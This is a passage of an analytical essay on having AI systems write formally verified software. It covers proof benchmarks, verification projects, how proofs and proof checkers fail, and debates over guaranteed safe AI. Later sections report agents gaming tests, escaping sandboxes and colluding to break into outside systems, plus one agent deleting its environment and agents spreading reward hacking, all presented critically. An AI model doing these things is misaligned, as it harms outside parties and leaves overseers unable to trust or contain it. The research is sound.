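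The reviewer should be someone who did not write the specification. Philipp warns that an agent that writes both the code and its tests can build the same misunderstanding into both. Similarly, a clerk who explained the policy wrongly may well approve a specification that contains the same error.

Before release, the office reruns the whole check in a clean copy, compiles the program and runs ordinary tests on the compiled version. It then stores the specification, code and proof together for later auditors. When the policy changes, the builder AI revises all three and the office repeats these steps.

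### From single functions to whole projects

Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 specifications in 2025 and tested nine general models on more than 2,000 tasks in each of three languages. At least one model solved 27% of the tasks in Lean, 44% in Rust with Verus and 82% in Dafny, while the best single model in each language solved 18%, 31% and 68% respectively. Most tasks asked for one function, and a solution typically took fewer than 100 lines. The choice of tasks could explain some of the difference between languages, but *AlgoVeri* used the same algorithms in all three and found the same order, with Gemini 3 Flash solving 40% in Dafny, 25% in Verus and 8% in Lean. Bursuc and colleagues suspected that Lean scores were low because models had mostly learned Lean from mathematics.

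Those scores are now out of date. In October 2026, Serbanuta and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved in Lean that all 1,007 VeriContest programs met their specifications. That took 1,325 theorems, at a median of 3.4 minutes and $1.20 each. In May, the best model had solved 14% of the problems in Verus. The test conditions favored the newer result, because the older model had one attempt and no tools, while the Lean agents could make up to 40 official submissions and test their work between them. But when Serbanuta and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 the 50 problems with the longest known proofs in Verus, with no tools and up to ten attempts, it solved 49, including 18 on the first attempt. Cheaper models can do most of this work. In another run, a small model tried every theorem and Opus took over where it failed. Together they proved all 1,325 again for a recorded $643.

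These tasks came with the code and specification already written, so they tested only the ability to write proofs. So did the 100 tasks that Lwin took from existing verification projects. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, working without special tools, solved between 93 and 100 of them. Under a stricter rule that rejects any proof relying on an unproved step elsewhere in the project, they solved 82 to 89.

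Whole projects have been harder for AI. *Vero*, by Ye and colleagues, tested agents on 43 small projects based on real software, each with specifications but no code. An agent had 90 minutes to write every function and prove every specification, and a project counted only if it was complete. The best agent, GPT-5.5 at a high effort setting, finished 27, and Claude Opus 4.8 finished eight. GPT-5.5 proved 87% of the specifications, but those it missed tended to depend on shared facts that it never found. Both models are older than the one that completed VeriContest, so these scores probably understate what AI can do now.

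*SeVerus* (November 2026) tested three models on 819 proof tasks from six Rust projects, gradually removing the supporting proof material. As more was removed, success fell and cost rose for all three models. A builder AI may therefore do better when extending a verified project than when starting one.

The invoice program is close in size to the tasks that AI now completes routinely. But in all of these proving and coding tests, the AI started from a finished formal specification, so the scores don't measure the work of finding out what the office wants.

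### Four larger efforts

Philipp's project started from published standards instead of finished specifications. His agents wrote most of a 78,000-line collection of security software, which includes encryption, secure web connections and a messaging client. The SPARK prover verified 49,280 proof obligations, each a fact that has to hold, such as that the program never reads past the end of a list. About 5,000 of these are for a component that a person wrote. For a few basic parts, such as the AES cipher, the proofs show that the code computes what it should. For the network protocols and the newer encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, they mostly show only that certain runtime errors, such as a number growing too large for its storage, cannot occur.

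Philipp estimates that supervising the agent took 20 to 40 times less time than comparable work by hand. The estimate comes from one encryption scheme, FrodoKEM, which took him about six hours to supervise, against roughly six weeks for a junior developer. That factor of 40 falls to about 20 when his review and the time spent preparing instructions for the agent are counted. He calls the comparison illustrative, and it covers proofs that the code is free of run-time errors, which are much easier than proofs that it is correct.

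The collection had defects even though every proof had gone through. In FrodoKEM, the agent always packed two bits into each number, which is right for the smallest version of the scheme but wrong for the larger ones. Published test values for the larger versions exposed the mistake. In the program for SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, the agent swapped two fields in the formula for the session keys. The opening exchange still worked, but the first encrypted message failed when Philipp connected the program to OpenSSH, a widely used implementation. The specifications didn't capture what the standards required in either case, so the incorrect code still passed the proofs.

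An engineer at AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools, had less success. He had an agent write a program and then asked it to prove that the program had no run-time errors. The agent proved very little and marked the failed checks as justified. Philipp's agents wrote code and proof together and followed a file of proof advice that they extended after each project, which may explain some of the difference.

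*lf-lean* (2026) describes a way to avoid writing a specification by hand for each piece of software. Theorem Labs had AI translate all 1,276 statements of a programming textbook from Rocq, another proof system, into Lean. For each statement, the company's software automatically generated a theorem that the translation had to satisfy, roughly that it is equivalent to the original. People only had to review the generator. Models completed 97% of the statements without help. Six very hard statements blocked the rest, and the models finished after people spent about 15 hours solving those six. The models failed completely when they handled more than nine interdependent statements at once, so the team gave them earlier translations as finished parts to build on.

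Theorem Labs estimates that writing the proofs by hand would have taken 2.5 person-years, more than 350 times as long as the 15 hours it counted. This ratio is rough, partly because the 15 hours exclude building the generator and the system that ran the agents. The manual estimate also uses a historical rate of 2,558 lines of verified code per person-year, which gives about two person-years for the original's 6,000 lines but ten for the translation's 25,000.

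The method is most useful for replacing old software. If the invoice office already had a program in an obsolete language, the specification could be that the new program makes the same decisions as the old one. The new program would then repeat the old one's mistakes.

Without an old program to copy, someone has to choose the specifications, and Syme (2026), in *Lean Squad*, left that to AI too. In his GitHub workflow, agents study a codebase, write specifications and prove theorems about it in Lean with almost no human labour. On three real codebases, they produced more than 1,200 machine-checked theorems and found bugs in a drone autopilot. Those bugs are useful to know about regardless of who chose the specifications, but the value of the theorems is harder to judge because the agents may have specified what was easy to prove. Anyone relying on the code therefore has to read the theorems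 to see what they cover.

Milnes worked much more closely with his agents. He implemented a textbook's 121 algorithm variants in Rust, 81 of them parallel, and then verified them in Verus. The verified version took him 1,123 hours, and he spent less than $7,000 on AI for the whole effort. The agents needed a lot of direction, and he eventually wrote almost 7,000 lines of coding standards, which they read before every task. When they told him that Verus couldn't do something, he often had them try it, and 107 of 168 such experiments succeeded.

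The result still contains some assumptions, such as when two values of an arbitrary type count as equal. The proofs do not cover the algorithms' running times. When an AI compared these with the times stated in the textbook, it found 16 faults in the parallel algorithms. Milnes calculates that a person has to review about a third of the verified code, mainly the specifications, and he considers that review the limiting factor now.

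Kleppmann said in December 2025 that a specialist still had to guide the AI, but he expected full automation within a few years. Milnes's project had a specialist guiding the AI. Philipp finished several of his later components in a single, largely unattended run, so the need for guidance may be falling, at least where good standards and test values already exist.

### When nobody attempts a proof

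When a proof would take more work than the task justifies, or nobody can specify the task precisely, an office can still have the AI write explicit code and check it with methods weaker than proof.

The office can restrict what the builder AI may write. The rules might require every loop to have a fixed maximum number of passes, and forbid the program from opening network connections or loading new code while it runs. A tool can check every line against these rules. If the rules are complete and the tool works, the invoice program cannot email bank details to a stranger, even if the rest of its code is wrong. It could still pay the wrong amount, because the rules limit the kind of code it contains but don't specify what the office wants it to do. Some programming languages have useful restrictions built in. Rust's compiler, for example, rejects many programs that would misuse memory, and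 Milnes estimates that type-safe languages reduce bugs by around 70%.

Another option is to hide the tests from the AI that writes the code. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) describes how the security company StrongDM does this. Three engineers there run a system in which no human writes or reviews code. Early on, their agents passed the tests with programs that returned "true" and did nothing useful. The engineers now write scenarios describing how a customer would use the product, hide them from the agents that write the code, and measure how often the software does what the customer needs. Agents also built replicas of services such as Slack and Jira, so the company can run thousands of these scenarios an hour without using the real services.

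Hidden tests prevent the AI from writing code to fit known answers, but like other tests they can miss cases nobody thought of. If the builder AI gets the score after each attempt, it can also adjust the program until the hidden tests pass, so the office should keep some tests for a single final run. At StrongDM an AI also judges the results, and Stanford Law School notes that it may miss the same problems as the AI that wrote the code. The office also can't judge a test suite by how much of the code it runs. Theorem Labs cites an analysis of about 100 large Java systems that found no meaningful relationship between the share of code run by tests and the number of bugs reported after release.

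Finally, a person can review each change line by line before it goes into the program. This is the only one of these methods in which someone reads the actual rule the program will apply, and it needs no formal specification. But wrong code can look right. A reviewer who didn't have the standard open could easily miss an error like the swapped fields in Philipp's SSH program. AI can also write code that is needlessly hard to read. Philipp's agent copied much of the FrodoKEM code for each version of the scheme instead of writing it once, and some of its comments did not match the code.

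Review works best when the program is short and the changes are small. If the office decides to accept invoices that are up to two pence over, only a line or two of the program should change. A reviewer who finds 400 changed lines has good reason to reject the update.

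## What a passed check does and does not show

When the checker accepts the invoice program, the office knows that a particular mathematical statement is true. Whether its money is safe depends on how accurately that statement describes the office, its computers and its records. Verified software has resisted skilled attackers well, and the faults people have found in it were mostly in parts the proof left out or assumed were correct.

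### The helicopter that attackers could not take over

The best evidence comes from HACMS, the DARPA programme that protected an autonomous helicopter. A team of professional attackers received the source code and design documents of several vehicles and tried to break in remotely. Physical tampering was not allowed, and the programme assumed that the hardware worked correctly (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017, *The HACMS program*).

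The attackers first had six weeks with the unmodified vehicles and found serious weaknesses in every one. They connected to a small quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the quadcopter themselves. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by the developers of seL4, the attackers could also have crashed Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird or sent it wherever they liked. The Little Bird is a helicopter with room for two pilots, but it can fly without them.

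Researchers then rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code, according to DARPA's *HACMS*. They proved that the new system never reads or writes memory it shouldn't, that it discards any message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials, and that it eventually acts on every valid message it receives. The attackers spent another six weeks with the full source code and could not get in. The proofs don't show that the quadcopter flies well, or that messages will reach it when someone jams the radio.

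In the next, harder test, the engineers put the unverified camera software in its own compartment on top of seL4 and gave the attackers full control of that compartment. They destroyed the camera software while the quadcopter was flying, but couldn't get out of the compartment or disturb the flight. In February 2017, the Little Bird helicopter flew itself around some hills in Arizona with people on board while malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer. Some subsystems failed, but the helicopter kept flying safely.

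Much of the helicopter's software had no proof. This was tolerable because of a theorem that seL4 prevents any component from changing data or gaining access beyond what a fixed policy allows. The engineers could therefore concentrate on the few components between an attacker and the flight controls. For example, the networking code was ordinary C, but an attacker who took it over could only tamper with encrypted messages and could not get a forged command to the flight computer. The seL4 developers say they had no overall proof of the helicopter's security. An informal argument connected their theorems to the safety of the flight.

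DARPA reports that nobody has hacked the system since, even at a public hacking contest. A failed attack shows only that those attackers failed in the time they had, and AI can now search for weaknesses much faster than they could. The proofs are more durable evidence because they rule out certain attacks by any attacker, however capable, as long as the proofs' assumptions hold.

### What the zlib proof covered

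The AI-written compression library that de Moura describes shows how much can depend on those assumptions. An engineer at the organisation that develops Lean had Claude rewrite zlib, a library found in countless systems, with very little guidance. Claude wrote a readable version in Lean, ran the library's existing tests on it, and then stated and proved theorems about it. The main theorem is that for all data *d* shorter than 2³⁰ bytes and every compression level *k*,

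decompress(compress(*d*, *k*)) = *d*.

The theorem would also hold for a program that passed the data through unchanged. The existing tests and other proofs about parts of the format provide the evidence that the program implements zlib. The theorem also covers only files that the program compressed itself, but an attacker would send a file made some other way.

In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer describes fuzzing this library, which means running it on huge numbers of randomly altered inputs to see what breaks it. Claude ran the tests. The programmer had first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up early. In about 19 hours and 105 million runs, the tests found no memory errors in the library's own code, but they did find two other bugs.

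One bug was in the code that opens ZIP archives, a part of the library that nobody had proved anything about. An archive records the size of its contents, and the program requested that much memory without comparing the figure with the size of the file. A 156-byte file that listed its contents as several exabytes therefore crashed the program.

The more serious bug was in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs rely on for jobs such as reserving memory. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + *n*. The largest number it could hold was 2⁶⁴ − 1, after which counting started again from zero. A request for 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes therefore gave

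24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which the computer stored as 23.

The runtime reserved 23 bytes, and the program then read a file into them, whatever the file's length. This is a buffer overflow, an error that attackers often use to take control of a program. A 156-byte archive was again enough to trigger it. Every version of Lean 4 had the bug until Lean's developers fixed it on 14 April and added checks that should turn similar overflows into crashes (Lean, 2026).

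The bugs did not contradict the theorem, which is about compression and decompression as mathematical functions. It assumes that the runtime runs them correctly, and it does not cover archives. But someone who had heard that the library was verified and used it to open a stranger's ZIP file would have been at risk.

CompCert, a verified C compiler, has a similar history. Fisher and colleagues report that a random testing tool found 325 bugs in various C compilers, including some in CompCert. The CompCert bugs were in an unproved part of the compiler and in its model of the hardware. Testing found a kind of error in every other compiler that about six processor-years of testing did not find in CompCert's verified part.

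### Requirements nobody wrote down

The archive crash happened because nobody had specified how the program should treat an impossible file size. More careful specifications have gaps too. The seL4 developers proved that, in a suitably configured system, no component can learn about another without permission, but the proof doesn't cover timing, so a component might still learn something from how long an operation takes. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* cites a 2024 paper that found ten specification bugs in real libraries, including an Amazon encryption library. The SSH program with the swapped fields, which had passed all its proofs, is another example.

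The office could make the same kind of mistake. Suppose its specification determines every decision and every change to the ledger but doesn't cover log files. A program could then pass the check while writing each supplier's bank details to a log that all staff can read.

De Moura argues that writing the proof exposes wrong assumptions, because the proof fails until someone corrects them. This works for assumptions the proof needs, but a missing requirement causes no failure, since nobody asked the AI to prove it. He also suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification and proving that the fast one gives the same results. The office would then be less likely to forget a rule about which invoices to pay, but it would still have to think separately about running time, memory and what information the program reveals.

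### Correct programs and false records

The office's records can also be wrong. Suppose the office has already paid £6,000 of a £10,000 order, but a clerk forgot to enter the payment. When another invoice for £6,000 arrives, the program finds no earlier payments in the ledger and approves the invoice, bringing the total paid to £12,000.

To see what went wrong, let *V* be the value of the order, *a* the amount of the new invoice, *L* the total that the ledger shows as paid and *P* the total the office has really paid. The proof guarantees that whenever the program approves an invoice,

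*L* + *a* ≤ *V*.

The office wanted *P* + *a* ≤ *V*. That follows only if the ledger never understates the payments, so that *L* ≥ *P*. Then

*P* + *a* ≤ *L* + *a* ≤ *V*.

No proof about the program can establish that *L* ≥ *P*, because that depends on clerks, banks and whoever can edit the ledger. But the office can check it, for instance by comparing the ledger with the bank statement every night and stopping approvals if the ledger is too low. This would not prevent every overpayment, but someone would notice an error within a day or so. If the ledger overstates the payments, the office won't overspend, but it will refuse invoices it should pay.

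Physical systems depend on many more facts like this. The essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives the example of the Mars rover Perseverance, whose engineers used formal verification to show that the landing software would not fail because of its own internal faults. The proof did not cover the landing itself or whether a transistor might break. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about 20% of the failure risk to software.

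### Sound programs that fail together

Programs that are each correct can also fail when they run together. Suppose nothing has been paid on the £10,000 order, and the office runs two copies of its program to process invoices faster. Two invoices for £6,000 each arrive at once. Each copy reads the ledger, finds no payments and approves one invoice, so the office again pays £12,000. Both copies have a valid proof, but the proof assumes that nothing else changes the ledger after the program reads it and before it records the payment.

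De Moura argues that if each component is proved to meet a shared specification, the combination is correct by construction. The two copies share a specification, but it isn't enough, because it leaves out what other programs may do to the ledger while a copy is running. His claim would hold here if the specification included a rule that only one program at a time may use the ledger, and if the ledger were proved to enforce that rule.

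Such rules are hard to write for larger systems. The seL4 developers listed reasoning about programs that run at the same time, and about how trusted components interact, among the main unsolved problems. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* reports that the version of seL4 for multicore processors remains unverified for this reason. Researchers have made progress on some protocols that let many computers agree on a result. De Moura describes a tool called Veil that proved one of them, Rabia, correct for any number of computers. During that work, Veil's developers found an inconsistency in an earlier verification of Rabia that two other tools had missed.

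According to Runtime Verification's *AI is making software harder to secure* (2026), a failure of this general kind happened in 2026, when the cryptocurrency project KelpDAO lost $292 million after an attacker compromised one outside system that vouched for messages. That system signed a forged message, and KelpDAO's code ran as written. The case shows how much can depend on one component's trust in another, though it isn't evidence of formally verified programs failing together, since there is no sign that these programs had proofs. Runtime Verification, which sells formal verification, argues that assumptions about trust often go unrecorded, and that writing a specification forces people to list every party the system trusts.

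### Can anyone specify harm?

The office can state what it needs from the ledger, but critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that anyone can define what counts as harm to people.

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. It claims that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating the virus in a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one cell, chosen for its simplicity, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Scientists would also need to measure the state of the body. A project at Google took years to map a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes.

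For some harms, it is unclear what to model. A genuine photograph can mislead people when someone shows it out of context. Similarly, whether a chatbot's answer misinforms depends on who sees it and where. The essay also raises the question of how a buyer could know that a DNA synthesiser was the machine described in its proof, with no hidden changes to the circuits. According to the essay, nobody has produced such proofs for today's drones or synthesisers, although they would be very valuable.

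*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by a developer of a widely used testing library, argues that the world model itself only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. The speaker would rather ask directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't happen.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this. They call harm a vague idea with disputed edge cases, and say that whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world. A measurable substitute may track harm well in ordinary cases but stop doing so once a capable system optimises for it. They propose proving narrower properties where possible. For example, one could prove that a DNA synthesiser will not make certain pathogens, or that an AI chip will stop working outside an approved area.

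A reader's reply to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* makes the same point, and objects that the essay criticises whole-body simulations when the actual proposals concern narrower questions. The objection is only partly right, because Tegmark and Omohundro also wanted software to prove that a virus was harmless before designing it, and the framework's example includes a model that relates molecules to disease. On those broader aims, the essay is more convincing than the reply. A synthesiser with a list of banned sequences is much more realistic, but the proof would cover only the list, and someone could still design a dangerous sequence that wasn't on it.

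The defenders' other answer is to limit the probability of harm instead of ruling it out. The world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. It also doesn't have to predict what people will do. It can allow for a range of behaviour, and the proof then has to hold for all of it. For example, a self-driving car might have to be safe whichever way a pedestrian steps. Allowing for a range is easier to defend than making a prediction, but a car that allows for everything a pedestrian might do may hardly be able to move.

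*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* would call the resulting figures estimates, which it does not object to. In his 2025 talk, Tegmark asks for something close to estimates when he proposes making it illegal to build general AI without at least quantitative limits on its risk. He again compares this with drug regulation, but drug companies get their figures from trials on patients, not from proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues also cite bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of engineering later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for mathematical models, and it doesn't depend on anyone having proved a bridge safe.

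Defenders also rely on monitors, and HACMS built one for the Little Bird. Verified software tracked the helicopter's position and overrode any command that would take it out of its permitted zone. In the final tests, neither malware loaded by a maintenance worker nor malware preinstalled on a camera could make the helicopter leave the zone. The engineers could build this monitor without defining harm, but it needed to know the helicopter's true position, and a helicopter can still do damage inside its zone.

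Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every safety method rests on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least sets them out where people can examine them. This seems right, though the critics could reply that a list of dangers does that too. They argue further that an AI could only threaten humanity if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean that accurate enough models of the world are possible. This argument is weaker, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while a proof of safety has to cover every plan the system might follow.

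The dispute matters less for narrow software than for a rule against deploying AI without a proof. People can state the properties that an invoice program or a firewall needs. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* broadly supports using AI to write verified software of this kind, but doesn't accept it as a substitute for other AI safety work.

### What auditors have to read instead

With a proof, an auditor of the invoice program no longer needs to follow the loop that adds up payments. The auditor reads the definition of a valid invoice, the list of assumptions and the list of modules that have no proof. The seL4 developers found that verification made their assumptions explicit, so they could concentrate their testing on those assumptions and on the critical unverified code.

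How much auditors have to read depends on the task. Fisher and colleagues compare CompCert, a compiler, with seL4, an operating system kernel. A compiler is correct if the program it produces behaves as the original program allows, which takes one sentence to say. A correct kernel has no short definition, so seL4's specifications are longer. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* cites a study of seL4 in which the length of the specifications grew roughly in proportion to the code. If that is typical, a program ten times as large has about ten times as much specification, and auditors of very large systems may still have more to read than they can manage.

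People also have to recheck the proof's assumptions over time. The proof for the invoice program stays valid as long as the program doesn't change, but its assumptions can become false when the office adds a second computer, changes banks or gives another department access to the ledger. Someone has to notice that such a change affects the proof.

### Code from an author nobody trusts

A specification that is good enough for an honest programmer may not be good enough for a hostile one. An honest programmer is unlikely to copy bank details into a public log, even if the specification doesn't forbid it, but a hostile one would look for an omission like that. When the office can't trust the programmer, it has to consider the worst program that could pass, not just likely mistakes. It may have to treat a builder AI as untrusted even if the company that made it is honest. De Moura warns that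 someone who corrupts a model's training data, or breaks into the service that provides it, could plant subtle flaws in everything the model writes.

A hostile author can attack the proof checker too. Lean files can contain small programs that run while Lean processes the proof. On 22 July 2026, Lean's developers fixed a bug, found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, that let such a program make the checker accept any statement, even a false one. The attack worked only if the program ran in the same process as the checker, where it already had cruder ways to cheat. The recommended procedure for checking possibly dishonest proofs was safe.

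Six days later Lean's developers fixed another bug, and this one did defeat the recommended procedure. The independent checker nanoda had a different bug, and Ramana Kumar, who discovered the one in Lean, showed that a single proof could exploit both. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576* explains that Lean normally catches the faulty step before it reaches the checker, so an author has to bypass the usual route to exploit the bug. An honest author would be very unlikely to do that.

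A second checker protects less against an author who is looking for flaws than against accidental errors. Dalrymple and colleagues give the usual calculation for backup components. If two components fail independently, each at most once in *n* cases, both fail together at most once in *n*² cases. Two checkers that each wrongly accept one bad proof in a thousand would then both accept only one in a million. This holds for accidents, but an author who is looking for flaws needs to find only one in each checker and combine them. A second checker still makes the attack harder, provided the office keeps both up to date.

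Proofs about the checker itself may eventually help. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2026) has used Lean to prove parts of a Lean checker correct, and the work has already exposed one bug that could have let a false proof through.

For code from an untrusted author, the office should have someone else write the specification, which should list the files and connections the program may use and forbid everything else. The office should check the proof on a separate machine, without running any of the author's programs in the same process as the checker. If a module has no proof, a careful review may be enough when the supplier is honest, but the office should isolate the module when the author is untrusted, as the HACMS engineers did with the camera software.

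## The AI that writes the software still acts

The precautions for code from an untrusted author all apply to the finished program, not to what the author does while writing it. To produce the invoice program, a builder AI will typically run commands, install a compiler and a prover, download libraries, test its work and hand parts of the job to other agents. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that its agents now run code themselves and delegate hours of work to one another. These are direct actions, though they take place in a development environment instead of the office's payment system. The proof checker can reject a bad program, but it can't undo what the builder did while writing it, such as sending a message or deleting a file.

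OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that had to recreate a software package during training. The agent exploited an unknown flaw in its testing interface to reach the original package, copied it into its submission and received a high score. If the task had also required a proof that the new package behaves like the old one, the copy would have met that requirement, even though the agent broke into a system to get it.

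### Break-ins during tests

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on hard security exercises, in which an agent has to break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they used a tool it had given them for installing software packages to post messages to each other and reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models.

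OpenAI let METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, examine the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have joined mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They could already produce the right answers by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had found those answers. Some agents refused to take part. The investigators relied on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse over a thousand very long transcripts, so the details are less certain than the overall picture.

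Much of the trouble came from tasks that may have had no solution. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during it were among those 198. A builder AI faces the same situation when an office gives it a specification that no program can meet.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models, each working alone, entered real outside systems during security exercises. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that most Python software comes from, and 15 systems installed it. An AI that builds software might well fetch libraries from that repository.

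Anthropic found that the models tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real and were willing to do harm to finish the task. It found no attempt to hide anything, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the exercise. When it recreated the Mythos 5 case in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic believes a correctly closed network would have prevented these four incidents. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a separate test, in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access.

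These cases probably overstate the danger from a builder AI that writes invoice software. The exercises asked the models to attack something, and both companies had switched off safeguards that customers' versions have. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. OpenAI found that using the public ChatGPT's instructions and software could reduce its model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in these exercises more than a hundredfold.

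Milder cases have occurred in ordinary work. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR took 24 of them from public documents and believes most of those happened in real use. The list can't show how common such behaviour is, because METR did not count the times nothing went wrong.

Even a well-documented case can be hard to interpret. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* relays a Financial Times report on a December 2025 outage at Amazon's cloud business. Engineers reportedly let a coding agent make changes, and it chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon blames misconfigured access controls and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. It also says the outage affected one service in one region. Both accounts of the cause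 may be true, since an agent with too much access can do damage that a restricted one can't.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Builder AIs increasingly work in teams, where one agent's bad habits can influence the others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments that tested this with 20,111 agents and six commercial models. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could therefore act honestly by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the problem. It cheated if it made the test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test required.

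In most of the experiments, all the agents used the same OpenAI model. Team members could open a shared record of their teammates' code, usually marked as accepted or rejected.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents, because it worked alone | 7% |
| An empty team record, with a note that code passing the tests counts as accepted | 33% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
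| A record with a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| A record with a teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

The gap between 4% and 94% comes from teams whose records built up naturally, so some of it may be due to some problems being more tempting to cheat on than others. But when Vaid controlled the record, a single accepted cheat raised cheating from 44% to 96%. The note about acceptance mattered even without an example to copy, since 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading it.

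Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better if it came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat was unlabeled in the record, compared with 82% when it was already marked as accepted.

Vaid also placed one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem in these networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a smaller experiment, however, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem after seeing a cheat accepted.

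Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks had the same kind of fault, so the percentages don't predict how often a real team would cheat. The choice of model also matters a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat.

A sound proof checker would reject such cheats. But if a specification is impossible to meet, an agent determined to pass may look for a way around the checker, much as OpenAI's agents looked for the scorer. The office should therefore count a justified report that the task is impossible as a success. Ye and colleagues did this by accepting proofs that no program could meet a specification.

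### Risks that remain when the program is sound

Checking the program doesn't remove the risk of harm during building, or the risk that someone steals the builder AI or uses it without permission. Stealing the builder AI is more dangerous than copying the invoice program, which only approves invoices, because the thief can have the builder AI write attack software.

Access to a model is hard to restrict when many organisations need it. Anthropic initially limited its Mythos model to about 40 companies because it was so good at finding security flaws. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (2026) that a handful of people in a private online chat, including an Anthropic contractor, gained access on the day of the announcement. The group reportedly did not use the model for attacks. A security executive quoted in the article thought a leak was nearly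 inevitable, since thousands of people at those companies probably had access.

Authorised customers can misuse a builder too. They might ask for a narrow, readable program that does something harmful, and the checker would accept a proof that it works as specified. Somebody has to decide which specifications the builder may accept.

The builder AI can also help make more powerful AI, as Drexler expected in his talk at EA Global (2018). The strategy's definitions don't rule this out. Code that trains a neural network can be narrow, readable and easy to test, even if the network it produces is general and unreadable.

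Anthropic already gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. Anthropic cautions that these speedups don't measure how much faster real training would become. It also worries that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as they build their successors. A rule about deployed software would not prevent this, so developers or regulators would need a separate limit on what software-writing AIs may build.

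Finally, an organisation with a builder AI will be tempted to let it do the work directly. The model that writes the invoice program could process the invoices itself if the office gave it new instructions and a login. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers involved, and in about two hours it found the cause and confirmed a fix, which would normally have taken two or three days. Few managers would wait for someone to specify and verify a diagnostic program instead.

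### Weaker builders, closed workshops and fewer of them

Defenders of the strategy can reply that the builder AI need not be the most powerful model available. AI already routinely completes tasks the size of the invoice program, and cheaper models can do much of the proving. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) found that agents were doing significant engineering work at AI companies. It judged that agents inside four of these companies could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to shut down. So for a time, at least, AI could build a lot of useful software but could not resist a serious effort to stop it. An organisation could keep using a model from that period.

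This would limit the damage a builder could do, but it wouldn't necessarily make the builder behave better. In Vaid's experiments, one accepted cheat raised the older GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%, while the much newer Opus 5.5 never cheated. The more ambitious versions of the strategy would also need capable builders, because rebuilding critical infrastructure software is much harder than writing an approval program.

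A second reply is that people can confine a builder AI much more tightly than an agent that acts directly. An agent that pays invoices needs access to the payment system, but a builder can receive a specification and return code and a proof without access to the office's money or the internet. This seems to me the best reply, because it follows from how the work is divided and doesn't assume that the builder is trustworthy.

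The 2026 incidents show how hard it is to isolate an AI. OpenAI's agents got out through the package tool, which would also be useful to an AI that writes software, and Anthropic's models had a connection that nobody knew was open. An office could install the packages in advance and leave the tool out. The software that enforces the isolation is also a good candidate for verification, as the HACMS tests with seL4 showed.

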